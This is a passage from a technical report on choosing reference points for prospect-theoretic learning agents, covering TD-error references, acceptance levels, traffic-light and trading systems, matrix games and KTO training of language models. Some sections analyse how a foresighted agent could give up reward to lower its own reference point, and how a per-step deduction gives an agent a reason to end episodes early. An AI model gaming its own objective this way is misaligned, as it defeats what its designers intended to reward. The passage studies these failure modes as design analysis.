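| Frozen at the start | b = 0, sure 4 | b = 10, gambles |
| Falls but never rises | b = 0, sure 4 | b = 4.04, sure 4 |
| Moving average capped at 5 | b = 5, sure 4 | b = 4.01, sure 4 |

All the entries are deductions from the rules. Freezing is the only change with a counterpart in the portfolio literature, where van Bilsen and colleagues compared constant and updated references. Updating increased overall risk-taking in their model, which favours freezing, but they modelled an investor and did not test a trained agent.

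Freezing the reference restores the earlier fixed-reference results, including their weakness. With the reference frozen at 10, an agent that now earns 4 stays in the loss region permanently and gambles every time the choice comes up, whereas the adaptive agent would have stopped after about ten steps. The designer therefore has to freeze the reference at a low level, and before a run of good rewards raises it.

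Letting the reference fall but not rise avoids both problems in the table. It also lets the agent in effect learn a floor from experience, because the reference approaches the worst reward that keeps recurring. For example, if rewards are usually 10 but drop to 0 on one step in 20, each zero lowers the reference by 5%, so it halves after 14 zeros, or about 280 steps, and in time approaches 0. Until then, the zeros still count as losses. Any outcome worse than those the agent has met will also count as a loss. As the reference falls, the agent becomes less cautious, as it does above a loose floor.

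Some evidence from people suggests that a falling reference helps. *Why Do Investors Sell Losers?* (Lee, Kräussl and colleagues, 2010) uses adaptation to losses to help explain why investors eventually sell a losing investment they have held too long. A reference that rises to each new peak and never falls produces extreme behaviour. *Consumption-investment decisions with endogenous reference point and drawdown constraint* (2022) cites a model by Li and colleagues in which a person with an S-shaped curve and such a reference never spends any amount between zero and the reference. The 2022 paper gets smoother spending by replacing the S-shaped curve with a concave one while keeping the same reference. However, a reference that only falls does not match how people adapt, since the students studied by Arkes and colleagues moved their reference points further after gains than after losses, so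 it would be a poor choice for an agent that has to predict human behaviour.

A reference point that can fall but not rise is easier for a foresighted agent to exploit. Under the moving average, a lowered reference drifts back up, and the agent needed 20 further steps to profit from throwing away a reward of 10 to lower its reference. If the reference cannot rise, the benefit is permanent and 16 steps are enough. The designer can remove this motive by having the agent choose each action as if the current reference will stay fixed, though its choices are then time-inconsistent.

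A cap on the reference point limits how much the agent can come to expect. A cap at or below the worst possible reward works as a per-step floor. A higher cap prevents gambling to escape losses only in some choices. With the cap at 5, the agent takes a sure 4 over a 30% chance of 10, but it prefers an even chance of 5 or 0 to a sure 3, because this second choice is the loss bandit with 5 added to every reward.

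The designer can also keep the cushion out of the average. If the reference updates on the original rewards, and the agent judges each reward plus c against it, the cushion stays at c. This is equivalent to setting the reference a fixed margin below the agent's recent average. With a margin of 2.5, the agent that is used to 10 judges the choice from 7.5 and takes the sure 4. The margin has to scale with the payoffs, so if they were all ten times larger, the agent would need a margin of about 25.

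Changing η does not solve the problem, because it slows or speeds up both the useful and the harmful adaptation. At η = 0.999, an added cushion takes about 693 steps to shrink by half, instead of 14. But after the reward falls from 10 to 4, the agent prefers the gamble for about 500 steps instead of 10.

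## What happens when the reference point is the agent's own value estimate?

An agent that learns from experience already keeps a running prediction of its future reward. Some algorithms use this prediction as the reference point, so the designer does not set one by hand, and the reference point changes as the agent learns.

### Learning from prediction errors

Many reinforcement-learning agents use temporal-difference (TD) learning. For each state and action, the agent stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. When it takes the action, it receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, which gives it a better-informed estimate of the same return. The difference between the new estimate and the old one is the TD error:

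δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The agent then corrects its prediction by adding hδ, where h is a small step size. For example, if it predicted −2 in a one-step task and got −5, the error is −3, and with h = 0.1 the prediction falls to −2.3. In a one-step task with a fixed h, this is the moving-average rule from the previous section.

### Treating the error as a gain or a loss

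A positive error means that the agent did better than it predicted, and a negative error means that it did worse. Risk-sensitive versions of TD learning treat these as gains and losses by passing the error through the value function before the update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + h v(δ)

The kink in v now lies at an error of zero, so the agent's reference point is its own prediction.

Beggs (2021), in *Reference Points and Learning*, traces the idea to Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), who multiplied positive and negative prediction errors by different constants. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to curves, including prospect theory's S-shaped curve. Beggs independently covered a wider class of functions, in which the felt gain or loss can depend on more than the difference between the outcome and the prediction.

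The predictions stay in units of reward, so an agent that always receives 10 in a one-step task learns to predict 10. This avoids a problem with Ramasubramanian and colleagues' recursion, which distorted the same sure reward again at every step.

### Where the predictions settle

A prediction stops moving, on average, when the upward and downward corrections balance:

E[v(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))] = 0

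Shen and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions converge to the solution of this equation from any starting values. The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, that the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, and that the slope of v stays between two positive limits. The power curve violates the last condition because it is infinitely steep at zero, so they suggest replacing a tiny stretch of it with a straight line. In an earlier version of his paper, Beggs (2015) proves the same convergence for one-step tasks.

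This equation means that an uncertain action cannot always stay in the gain region. As with the expected return, the average difference from the reference is zero, so if outcomes vary, some must fall below the agent's prediction.

Starting with low predictions only delays this, because they converge to the same values anyway. Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't help either. In a task that never ends, the constant raises every prediction by c/(1 − γ), so the error changes by

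c + γc/(1 − γ) − c/(1 − γ) = 0

and the cushion disappears.

### Why these losses do not make the agent gamble

Losses relative to a prediction are less dangerous than losses relative to a fixed reference point. Consider the loss bandit again, with α = 0.6 and λ = 2.5. The prediction Q for the gamble between −5 and 0 settles where

(0 − Q)^0.6 = 2.5 × (Q + 5)^0.6

which gives about −4.11. The prediction for the sure arm settles at −2. The agent therefore takes the sure arm, although an agent with these parameters and x0 = 0 would gamble.

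Once learning has converged, each option has an average felt value of zero relative to its own prediction, so felt value cannot rank the options. The agent instead chooses the option with the highest prediction. It therefore avoids the problem with scoring each policy against its own average, which gave every certain return a score of zero.

The fixed point also shows which gambles the agent will accept. For a one-step gamble X, the average of v(X − m) falls as m rises, and it reaches zero when m is the prediction. The prediction therefore exceeds a sure payoff c exactly when

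E[v(X − c)] > 0

An agent with x0 = c would take the gamble under the same condition. The settled agent therefore chooses as if its reference point were the sure payoff, which was one of the safer benchmarks for the loss bandit. Beggs proves a related result for tasks with many steps, that the best action in each state maximises the average felt value measured from that state's own predicted return.

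The TD error does not include rewards the agent has already collected, so an early loss gives the agent no reason to gamble to win it back. Beggs describes this behaviour as forward-looking. He also shows that the agent's preferences are consistent over time if the current state and action determine the current reward, but generally not if rewards are random.

These results apply only after learning has settled. Suppose two actions have both given a reward of 10 for a long time, so both predictions start at 10. Now one gives a sure 4, and the other gives 10 with a 30% chance and 0 otherwise. Trying the sure action lowers its prediction by 7.33h, and trying the gamble lowers its prediction by 6.97h on average. An agent that always picks the higher prediction will therefore gamble about 51% of the time at first, compared with about 46% for an ordinary TD agent. The predictions eventually settle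 at 4 for the sure action and about 0.50 for the gamble, and the agent stops gambling.

### Gambles that remain after learning

Because the value function is convex for losses, the agent still accepts some lopsided bets that lose on average. For the bet with a 99% chance of 1 and a 1% chance of −300, the average is −2.01, but the agent's prediction settles at about +0.35, so it would accept the bet even if it could refuse and receive 0. With α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25 instead, the prediction is about −3.03 and the agent refuses.

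Shen and colleagues explain such choices through a "subjective probability", which is where the prediction falls between the worst and best outcomes. In this bet, with α = 0.6, the agent acts as if the chance of losing 300 were about 0.2% instead of 1%. They show that such an S-shaped curve overweights high probabilities and underweights low ones, the opposite of the usual weighting function. The agent therefore undervalues small chances of large gains. With α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, it values a 1% chance of gaining 30 at about 0.06, so it takes the sure 1 instead.

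A designer can remove the remaining bad gambles by changing the shape of v. If v consists of two straight lines and is steeper for losses, it is concave, and Jensen's inequality gives

0 = E[v(X − Q)] ≤ v(E[X] − Q)

Since v is negative below zero, Q cannot exceed E[X]. The agent therefore never prefers a gamble to a sure payoff equal to the gamble's mean, even though it still experiences losses. With λ = 2.5, it predicts about −6.41 for the bet above. Beggs notes that this version matches Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, in which people weigh outcomes below a gamble's certainty equivalent more heavily than those above it.

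Resetting the reference at every step can also make the agent too cautious. Suppose it wins or loses 1 with equal probability on each of 100 steps, without discounting. With α = 0.6 and λ = 2.5, each step lowers its prediction by about 0.64, so it would give up about 64 in reward to avoid the whole series, even though the total is usually within 20 of zero. The agent resembles the investor in the previous section who refuses a good stock because the reference resets every day.

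### Can an acceptance level put every outcome among the gains?

Shen and colleagues' update rule has one more parameter, the acceptance level, which the agent subtracts from each felt value. They call it x0, but θ stands for it below because x0 already means the reference point:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + h[v(δ) − θ]

The predictions now settle where the average felt value equals θ. If θ is positive, they settle lower, so that outcomes feel like gains on average. Shen and colleagues set θ to 0 in their experiment and do not propose using θ to keep an agent in the gain region. The calculations below apply their equations to that purpose and are not in their paper.

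In a one-step task, the prediction is at or below an action's worst outcome exactly when

θ ≥ E[v(X − worst outcome)]

For the gamble in the loss bandit, the right-hand side is half of 5^0.6, or about 1.31. A high enough acceptance level can therefore keep the agent from gambling, but it also changes the learned values.

| Acceptance level θ | Prediction for sure −2 | Prediction for −5 or 0 | Average return given up to avoid the gamble |
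|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | −4.11 | 1.61 |
| 1 | −3.00 | −4.91 | 1.41 |
| 1.31 | −3.57 | −5.00 | 0.93 |
| 2.63 | −7.00 | −7.75 | 0.25 |

The agent's predictions no longer match its returns. If d is the gain whose felt value is θ, the agent's prediction for a sure payoff is too low by d. Adding d to its prediction for a gamble gives the gamble's certainty equivalent, which is compared in the last column with the gamble's average of −2.5. At θ = 1.31 the agent gives up 0.93 to avoid the gamble, the same amount as an agent with x0 fixed at the floor of −5. Raising θ further makes the agent less cautious, just as lowering a loose floor does.

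The agent now chooses between a gamble and a sure payoff c as if its reference point were c − d. A small margin d can be useful even if it leaves some outcomes in the loss region. For the bet with a 1% chance of −300, an acceptance level of θ = 0.31 gives a margin of 0.14, which is just enough to make the agent refuse. A negative acceptance level puts the reference point above the sure payoff. At θ = −3.79 it is 2 above, so the agent in the loss bandit gambles again.

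For longer tasks, Shen and colleagues prove limits on the settled errors, which they use to decide how much of the curve the algorithm needs. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, no settled error is below

d − 2r_max/(1 − γ)

A designer can therefore choose θ so that d is at least 2r_max/(1 − γ), which guarantees that every settled error is a gain. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the smallest such d is 200, which corresponds to θ of about 24.

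The drawback is that the agent subtracts d at every step, so in a task that never ends its predictions fall by d/(1 − γ), or 20,000, although the true returns lie between −100 and 100. The shift is the same for every action, so it does not by itself change their ranking. But a neural network would have to learn small differences between action values near −20,000, and the agent would be almost risk-neutral. The bound is also often much higher than necessary. For the loss bandit it gives d = 10, when about 1.57 is enough.

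If episodes can end, the deduction also gives the agent a reason to stop early, just as a per-step reference does when it is too high. With d = 1.57, a step of useful work that earns 1 is worth −0.57 to the agent. Filling the remaining steps with rewards of 0 works here too, if the agent applies the same update to those steps.

Shen and colleagues point out that the acceptance level could differ between states and actions. A designer might use this to give risky actions a larger margin, but the agent could then rank sure payoffs in the wrong order. If one action pays a sure 3 with d = 1.57 and another pays a sure 2 with d = 0, their predictions are 1.43 and 2, so the agent chooses the smaller payoff.

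### Inferring the reference point from behaviour

A designer who wants to model people needs to know whether people use their predictions as reference points. Shen and colleagues tested this with 30 people who played 80 rounds of an investment game. In each round, players decided three times how much to invest, from 0 to 3 euros, and the amount determined which market they faced next. The researchers fitted three models to each person's choices. One applied the S-shaped curve to the TD error, another applied it to the reward with a reference point of zero, and the third was ordinary TD learning.

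They compared the models with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The TD-error model scored 500 points lower than ordinary TD learning, and the reward model scored 23 points lower. Most participants' curves were concave for positive errors and convex for negative ones, as prospect theory predicts. In this game, predictions described people's reference points much better than zero did, but the study covers only one game and a small group.

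Ratliff and Mazumdar (2019), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, address the reverse problem of recovering an agent's value function from its actions. They simulate agents that learn from transformed TD errors in a grid where some squares give rewards and others give penalties. Their algorithm then adjusts the parameters of a value function until the resulting policy matches the agents' recorded behaviour.

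The experiments covered five kinds of agent, with 1,000 recorded runs each. The recovered policies always reproduced the agent's most likely path, and the average distance between the true and recovered action probabilities was between 0.010 and 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. A slightly different value function, which smooths the steep part near the reference point, fitted an agent with the ordinary power curve equally well. A close match in behaviour therefore does not prove that the algorithm has found the agent's actual value function.

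Ratliff and Mazumdar fix both the reference point and the acceptance level θ at zero and leave open how to estimate them. Part of the answer follows from the fixed point. If the agent treats a nonzero error as neutral while θ stays at 0, then in a task that never ends, all its predictions shift equally and its choices stay the same, so an observer could not infer the reference point from them. A nonzero θ creates a margin that does affect choices, so an observer could in principle estimate it.

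Language models' choices are harder to interpret because the wording of a question can change them even when the outcomes stay the same. Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, collected 11,519 choices from GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick. Each of the four risk scenarios appeared in its original wording, in two paraphrases and in a mirrored version with the opposite gain or loss wording. Without extra information about the options, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording. The effect was smaller when the models had more information, although Gernand warns that a change in prompt format may explain part of the difference. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

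The effect can also change direction. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on an original scenario and an edited one. Loss wording raised Jev's probability for the risky option by about 34 percentage points in the original but lowered it by about 11 points in the edited version. A designer therefore cannot infer such a model's reference point from the payoffs or from its response to a single scenario, and would have to repeat the earlier loss-bandit test with each wording the model will be used with.

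## How have prospect-theoretic learning systems set the reference point?

Published systems use most of the kinds of reference point described so far, including zero, a baseline policy, a moving average and the agent's own estimates. The first to combine cumulative prospect theory with reinforcement learning was a traffic-light controller, described by Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*. It compared each driver's delay with the delay under lights that follow a fixed timetable.

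*Prospect-Theoretic Q-Learning* (Borkar and Chandak, 2021) modified a standard method for learning action values so that future reward passes through a curve bent around a reference point. *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (Ethayarajh et al., 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains language models on responses that people have marked as good or bad. The table compares these systems with others from earlier sections.

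| System | Reference point | What it applies to | Does it move? | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prashanth and colleagues, traffic lights | Delay under fixed-timetable lights | Each driver's delay on a path | No | To match how road users judge delays |
| Ramasubramanian and colleagues, navigation around obstacles | Zero | Each step's cost plus the discounted value of what follows | No | To make the agent behave like a human user |
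| Borkar and Chandak, Q-learning | A point built into the curve | Each perceived future reward | No | To model a controller with distorted perception |
| Shen and colleagues, TD learning | The agent's own prediction | Each prediction error | Yes, as the agent learns | To describe people's choices |
| Lepel and Barakat, bandits, grid and trading | 0, 1 and several values | The whole episode's return | No | To show the effect of a person's reference point |
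| Waldner and colleagues, two-player games | Past payoffs, learned values or the opponent's payoffs | Each learned action value | Yes | To model adaptation, expectations and social comparison |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO | The model's average shift from its starting point | Each rated response | Yes, during training | To compare a response with the others the model could give |

### Traffic lights judged against a timetable

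Prashanth and colleagues' controller chooses which traffic lights turn green together in a simulated road network. It observes the queue in each lane, the time since each light turned red, and how far each driver's delay is from the reference. The reference for each path through the network is the delay on that path under the pre-timed lights, so a shorter delay counts as a gain and a longer one as a loss.

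The score for each path is the CPT value of its drivers' delays, with α = 0.88, λ = 2.25 and weighting exponents of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The total score is the average of the path scores, weighted by each path's share of the traffic. To improve this score, the training algorithm changes all the policy's parameters at once by small random amounts. It simulates the traffic with those changes and with the opposite changes, estimates both CPT values from the sorted delays, and moves the parameters toward the better result.

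They trained three controllers this way for 200 rounds each and tested each in 100 new simulations. The first maximised the average gain in delay, the second the average felt value with undistorted probabilities, and the third the full CPT value. According to slides by Prashanth and colleagues, the controllers' most common test scores were about −236, −101 and +27, respectively. The pre-timed lights scored −46.14.

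The ranking of the three controllers is weak evidence for the method because only one of them was trained to maximise what the test measured. A reviewer for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where the paper appeared, called the result unsurprising for this reason. The comparison with the pre-timed lights is more informative. Every score in the first two controllers' histograms is below the pre-timed lights' −46.14, so by this measure those controllers were worse than the timetable they were supposed to improve on.

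The pre-timed lights' own score of −46.14 suggests that the reference was a typical delay, measured separately. If the simulation had instead compared each driver's delay with the same driver's delay in an identical run under those lights, every difference would have been zero, and so would the score. Random variation around a typical delay produces both gains and losses, and the losses count for more. With these parameters, an even chance of gaining or losing d has a felt value of about −0.60 × d^0.88.

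### Risk-seeking spread across drivers

In this system, gambling to escape losses would mean dividing delay unequally among drivers, because the CPT value for a path treats its drivers' delays as the possible outcomes of a single gamble.

Suppose every driver on a path faces a delay 10 minutes longer than the reference. The felt value is −2.25 × 10^0.88, or about −17.07. If the controller instead gave half the drivers no extra delay and the other half 24 extra minutes, the felt value would be −2.25 × 0.454 × 24^0.88, or about −16.74, where 0.454 is the distorted weight of one-half. The controller would choose the unequal division, although it raises the average extra delay from 10 minutes to 12. It would still do so if the delayed half faced up to about 24.5 extra minutes.

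Raising the neutral delay by 20 minutes removes this preference. A delay of 10 minutes for everyone then counts as a gain of 10, with a felt value of 7.59. The unequal division gives half the drivers a gain of 20 and the rest a loss of 4, with a felt value of about 2.41, so the controller divides the delay evenly. But the reference point would no longer describe drivers who compare a journey with their usual one. These numbers follow from the published parameters, and the paper does not report how the trained controllers divided delays among drivers.

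Prashanth and colleagues describe people's tendency to play safe with gains and take risks with losses as a salient feature of the theory, not as a defect. They use it to motivate treating gains and losses separately. In their example, a person prefers an even chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $500. The controller's parameters reproduce that preference.

### The reviewer's question

The paper calls using a reference point an important recommendation of cumulative prospect theory (CPT). Another ICML reviewer responded, "Do we need per-application guidelines for choosing these reference points?" The reviewer also asked whether the system's designer is supposed to know a person's CPT parameters in advance and, if so, where those parameters come from.

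The traffic experiment used average parameters for a population, and the reviewer wondered whether an application such as driving directions should use each user's own preferences. The reviewer considered CPT more idiosyncratic than expected utility, and knew of at least one earlier attempt to use it in reinforcement learning that was unpublished because no one had resolved this issue.

The timetable reference shows why a guideline would be useful. It is reasonable on the day the new lights replace the old ones, when drivers still remember their usual delays. A year later, they may regard the new delays as normal, and newcomers to the city never experienced the old ones. A designer who wants to predict satisfaction would then have to update the reference, which brings back the problems of adaptation, while one who only wants to avoid making traffic worse than it was could leave the reference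 alone.

Prashanth and colleagues apply CPT to the total return of a policy, but people receive rewards in sequence and may change their preferences along the way. The reviewer also asked whether applying CPT to the total rules out such changes. It largely does if the reference point is fixed and the total is known. An agent with a fixed reference point may still take more risk after a loss, but only because it is further from that point.

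Prashanth's slides list as unfinished a crowdsourcing experiment to check the CPT objective with real people and work to make the method robust when the value and weighting functions are unknown. The simulated drivers had the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from choices between gambles, so the simulation could not show whether real drivers would prefer the resulting lights.

### A Bitcoin trader with several reference points

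Lepel and Barakat varied the reference point directly. They trained a trading agent on Bitcoin prices from May 2018 to March 2022. At each step, the agent chose between a position that profits if the price rises, one that profits if it falls, and staying out of the market. Training lasted 100 episodes of 25 steps each.

The reward at each step is the logarithm of the portfolio's value divided by its value one step earlier, after trading fees and borrowing costs. Adding these logarithms over an episode cancels every value except the first and the last:

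return = log(final value / starting value)

A reference of x0 = 0 therefore means breaking even, x0 = log(1.1) ≈ 0.095 means a 10% profit, and x0 = log(0.9) ≈ −0.105 means a 10% loss. Not every reward has a reference this easy to interpret.

It also lets a designer predict when the trader would gamble. Suppose that on the last step the portfolio is at its starting value, and the trader can stay out or take a position with an even chance of gaining or losing 10%. The average log return of the position is about −0.005. The table gives felt values for α = 0.88, λ = 2.25 and no probability weighting.

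| Reference point | Stay out | Take the position | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% profit | −0.284 | −0.274 | Take the position |
| Break even | 0 | −0.092 | Stay out |
| 10% loss | 0.138 | 0.122 | Stay out |

An agent with a profit target as its reference point takes a gamble that it would decline with a break-even reference, because winning would be just enough to reach the target.

The experiment did not measure this. Lepel and Barakat plotted the median CPT value over ten runs during training for each reference point. The curves were higher for lower reference points, but as explained in the section on floors, that would happen even if the agent made the same trades.

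The same caution applies to the exponent. Lower values of α gave higher CPT values in this test, but the returns are smaller than 1, and raising a number between 0 and 1 to a smaller power makes it larger. A log return of 0.05 has a felt value of about 0.072 when α = 0.88 and about 0.166 when α = 0.6. To find out whether a reference point changed the agents' risk-taking, a researcher would have to compare how often they took each position and how widely their final portfolio values varied.

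Setting a floor would also be difficult in this task. The logarithm of a portfolio's value has no lower limit as that value approaches zero, and a bet on a falling price can lose everything if the price doubles. Future prices could produce a worse episode than any in the historical data.

In the trading test, Lepel and Barakat varied the reference point x0 to illustrate how a user perceives returns, since they expect user data to supply it in practice. They used x0 = 0 for the bandits and x0 = 1 for the grid with a rare prize of one million, without explaining either value. The choice between 0 and 1 hardly matters in the grid, because reaching the goal gives 50,000, far more than an agent loses by crossing one or two penalty cells. Any fairly direct route to the goal therefore ends far above either reference point.

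They do discuss how to choose the rest of the value function. Researchers usually keep Kahneman and Tversky's formula and estimate its exponents from surveys or observed choices, but users could also design a function to suit their own goals. They contrast this with learning from human feedback, in which an AI system learns people's preferences from how they compare or rate its outputs. A CPT model is easier to interpret and needs less feedback, but its functions are fixed, so it adapts less well when preferences change. They suggest using CPT to set an initial reward and then refining that reward with feedback.

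### Matrix games with a moving reference

Of the researchers in the table, only Waldner and colleagues compare different reference-point rules in the same tasks. In the 50,000-round runs described earlier, simulated people and ordinary reward-maximising agents play seven games, each with two actions per player. Each game has one version where the learning players remember nothing and another where they remember the last two rounds.

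The paper describes four kinds of reference point: a fixed one, a moving average of the player's own payoffs (see the section on adaptation), one derived from the values the player has learned to expect, and a moving average of the opponent's payoffs, which represents social comparison. The results section compares the last three.

One of the two kinds of simulated person, the "aware" player, knows all the payoffs, assumes the opponent will make the best reply to each of its actions, and picks the action with the higher felt value. The reference point cannot affect its choices in any important way. The player compares one certain payoff with another, and because v rises with the payoff, it picks the larger one wherever the reference lies. Two aware players therefore behaved the same way under every reference rule.

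The "learning" player does face uncertainty. It learns by trial and error a value for each combination of its own action and the opponent's, and estimates how often the opponent chooses each action. It then applies CPT to these values to choose an action. The table shows where the reference rule made a difference in the last 5,000 rounds.

| Game | Effect of the reference rule |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Nearly all players betrayed each other. A learning player cooperated about 10% of the time against an aware player under the opponent-based rule, and two learning players with memory departed from mutual betrayal under the moving average |
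| Matching pennies | With memory, some learning players chose one action nine times as often as the other under the moving-average and opponent-based rules |
| Stag hunt (risky cooperation or a safe smaller payoff) | Without memory, learning players chose cooperation under the two moving averages, but under the value-based rule they mixed their actions against each other and played safe against an ordinary agent |
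| Battle of the sexes (coordination with conflicting favourites) | Without memory, some learning players played a worse action about 10% of the time under the two moving averages, but not under the value-based rule |
| Chicken | Without memory, learning players did better than ordinary agents under the opponent-based and value-based rules |
| Crawford's counterexample | None: every pairing settled on fixed actions |
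| Ochs' game | Without memory, CPT changed nearly half the learning player's choices under the opponent-based and value-based rules |

The reference rule therefore changed some pairings in most games, but no rule had the same effect throughout. Waldner and colleagues could not explain several of the departures, which often had little effect on the rewards. They found no clear overall advantage for either the simulated people or the ordinary agents.

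The result in battle of the sexes illustrates a problem of scale. The learning player subtracts the reference from its learned values, which build up over many rounds, but the moving average puts the reference on the scale of a single round's payoff, between 2 and 3 in this game. Waldner and colleagues report that the learned values were so far above the reference that the flattening of the gain curve hid the difference between the two actions.

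Suppose the learned values of two actions are about 30 above the reference and differ by 0.15. With α = 0.88, the difference in felt value is about 0.09. In the experiment, any difference below 0.1 counts as a tie and the player picks at random between tied actions, so the player would sometimes choose the worse one. If the reference instead lay halfway between the two values, one would be a gain and the other a loss. The difference in felt value would be about 0.33, so the player would choose the better action every time. Ties on about one round in five would be enough to produce the 10% of bad choices.

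The value-based rule avoids this mismatch because the reference and the learned values have the same units. But the reference can drift far from any payoff the player could receive. In the prisoner's dilemma with memory, payoffs lie between −3 and 0, yet value-based references rose above 20 in some cases and fell below −30 in others. A designer could not interpret such a number as a normal payoff, even if it works correctly as a point between two learned values.

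### A higher reference in the game of chicken

Chicken is the game closest to the question of gambling. Each player either swerves or drives straight on. Both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1. A player who maximises average reward drives on if they believe the probability that the opponent will drive on is below 10%.

When a player keeps swerving while its opponent drives on, the moving average of its own payoffs approaches −1, but the average of its opponent's payoffs approaches 1. The table gives the highest p at which such a player would drive on in a single round. The last column uses the paper's CPT parameters.

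| Reference point | Undistorted probabilities | With probability weighting |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (own recent payoffs) | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 0 (starting value) | 6.3% | 1.8% |
| 1 (opponent's recent payoffs) | 13.5% | 6.8% |

A player that compares itself with a more successful opponent is more willing to risk a crash. If it doesn't distort probabilities, it takes more risk than a player who maximises average reward, because it counts every outcome except winning as a loss. Probability weighting exaggerates the small chance of a crash and makes the player cautious again, but the risk it accepts is still nearly five times as high as when the reference point is based on its own payoffs.

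This calculation could explain why learning players did well against ordinary agents under the opponent-based rule, since in chicken the player who refuses to swerve can win the better payoff. It does not prove that explanation, because the simulated players choose using learned values rather than single-round payoffs. It suggests that an agent that judges its reward by what others receive could start taking risks when a competitor does well, even if its own reward has not changed.

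### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

KTO applies a reference point to something other than the payoff from a task. In many methods for training a language model on human preferences, people choose the better of two responses to the same request, but KTO needs only a label marking each response as desirable or undesirable.

The method starts by measuring how much training has changed the probability of a response:

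r = log(probability under the model being trained / probability under the starting model)

A response that has become twice as likely has r = log 2, or about 0.69, and one that has become half as likely has r = −0.69. The felt value is

v = λ_D σ(β(r − z0))  for a desirable response

v = λ_U σ(β(z0 − r))  for an undesirable response

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. β sets how sharply the curve bends, λ_D and λ_U weight the desirable and undesirable examples, and z0 is the reference point. Training raises the average of v, making desirable responses more likely relative to z0 and undesirable ones less likely.

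The reference z0 is the average value of r over the current model's own responses. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the current model and the starting one, so it starts at zero and measures how far training has moved the model. The idea behind this reference is that people judge a response relative to the others the model could have given.

Calculating z0 exactly would require sampling new responses throughout training. KTO instead pairs requests in a training batch with responses written for other requests, and averages r over these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, it uses zero, because the true divergence can't be negative. For example, if four mismatched pairs have r values of 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, then z0 is 0.2.

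With β and λ_D both equal to 1, a desirable response that has become twice as likely has a felt value of 2/3 when z0 = 0. If training has since raised z0 to log 4, the same response has a felt value of 1/3 and now counts as a loss. The reference therefore shifts as the model changes. KTO treats z0 as a constant when it calculates each update, so the update does not account for any gain in the score from lowering the reference. This resembles an agent that does not foresee how its reference will move.

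For desirable responses, the curve is concave above z0 and convex below it, as in prospect theory, but it has no kink and levels off completely instead of continuing to fall. Its slope is greatest at z0. With β = 1, an example four units away from z0 has only about 7% as much influence on training as one at z0. Training therefore does little to raise the probability of a desirable response that is still very unlikely. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this can help when the marks contain mistakes, since the examples hardest to fit may be wrongly marked.

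KTO applies its value function to changes in the probability of whole responses, whereas gambling for resurrection requires a value function over uncertain returns. KTO's convex region therefore does not by itself make the trained model gamble when it is behind on a task. The model could still learn to gamble if people marked risky choices as desirable, but moving the reference point z0 would be an indirect way to prevent that.

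KTO also leaves out probability weighting, which Lepel and Barakat consider a limitation. In *Online Alignment as Perceptual Loss*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) later proposed variants of KTO and other training methods. These variants limit how far each word's probability may move from the one a comparison model gives it, to imitate people's distorted perception of probability.

These variants also periodically replace the comparison model with a recent copy of the model being trained. Each replacement resets r to zero for every response, and z0 with it, so a response has to become more likely again to count as a gain. Liu and colleagues report that their variants, trained on existing data, can match methods that generate new responses during training. They aimed to make training cheaper and more flexible, and they tested the quality of the models' answers, not their attitude to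 risk.

### Imitation or avoidance?

None of the researchers in the table chose a reference point to keep an agent out of the convex loss region. Most wanted to imitate or predict people, so their models should reproduce risk-seeking below the reference. Lepel and Barakat present the gamble in the loss bandit as an advantage over an exponential utility, under which the agent stays cautious throughout. Waldner and colleagues use moving references to explore how people might behave in competition with AI systems, but do not claim to predict that behavior.

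Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021) come closest to a safety motive in *Deep CPT-RL*. They trained a simulated robot to move through a crowd by maximising the CPT value of the reward for the whole episode. They argue that people's way of handling risk benefits an artificial agent because it takes rare but serious events into account and treats gains and losses differently. In their tests, a suitably configured CPT agent had fewer bad outcomes than an agent that maximised average reward, and its best outcomes were only slightly worse.

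Their result is consistent with the earlier examples, in which loss aversion and probability weighting produced caution. Their argument depends on these features of the objective, not on setting the reference point below every outcome. The same agent could still become risk-seeking if it expected to finish below its reference point.

Lepel and Barakat warn that a badly specified CPT objective could be harmful, and that a system that learns its value function from data could reinforce undesirable biases. They recommend careful calibration and validation before anyone uses such a system with people. But calibrating to human data only makes the agent a more accurate model of a person. If the person would gamble to recover a loss, a well-calibrated agent will too.
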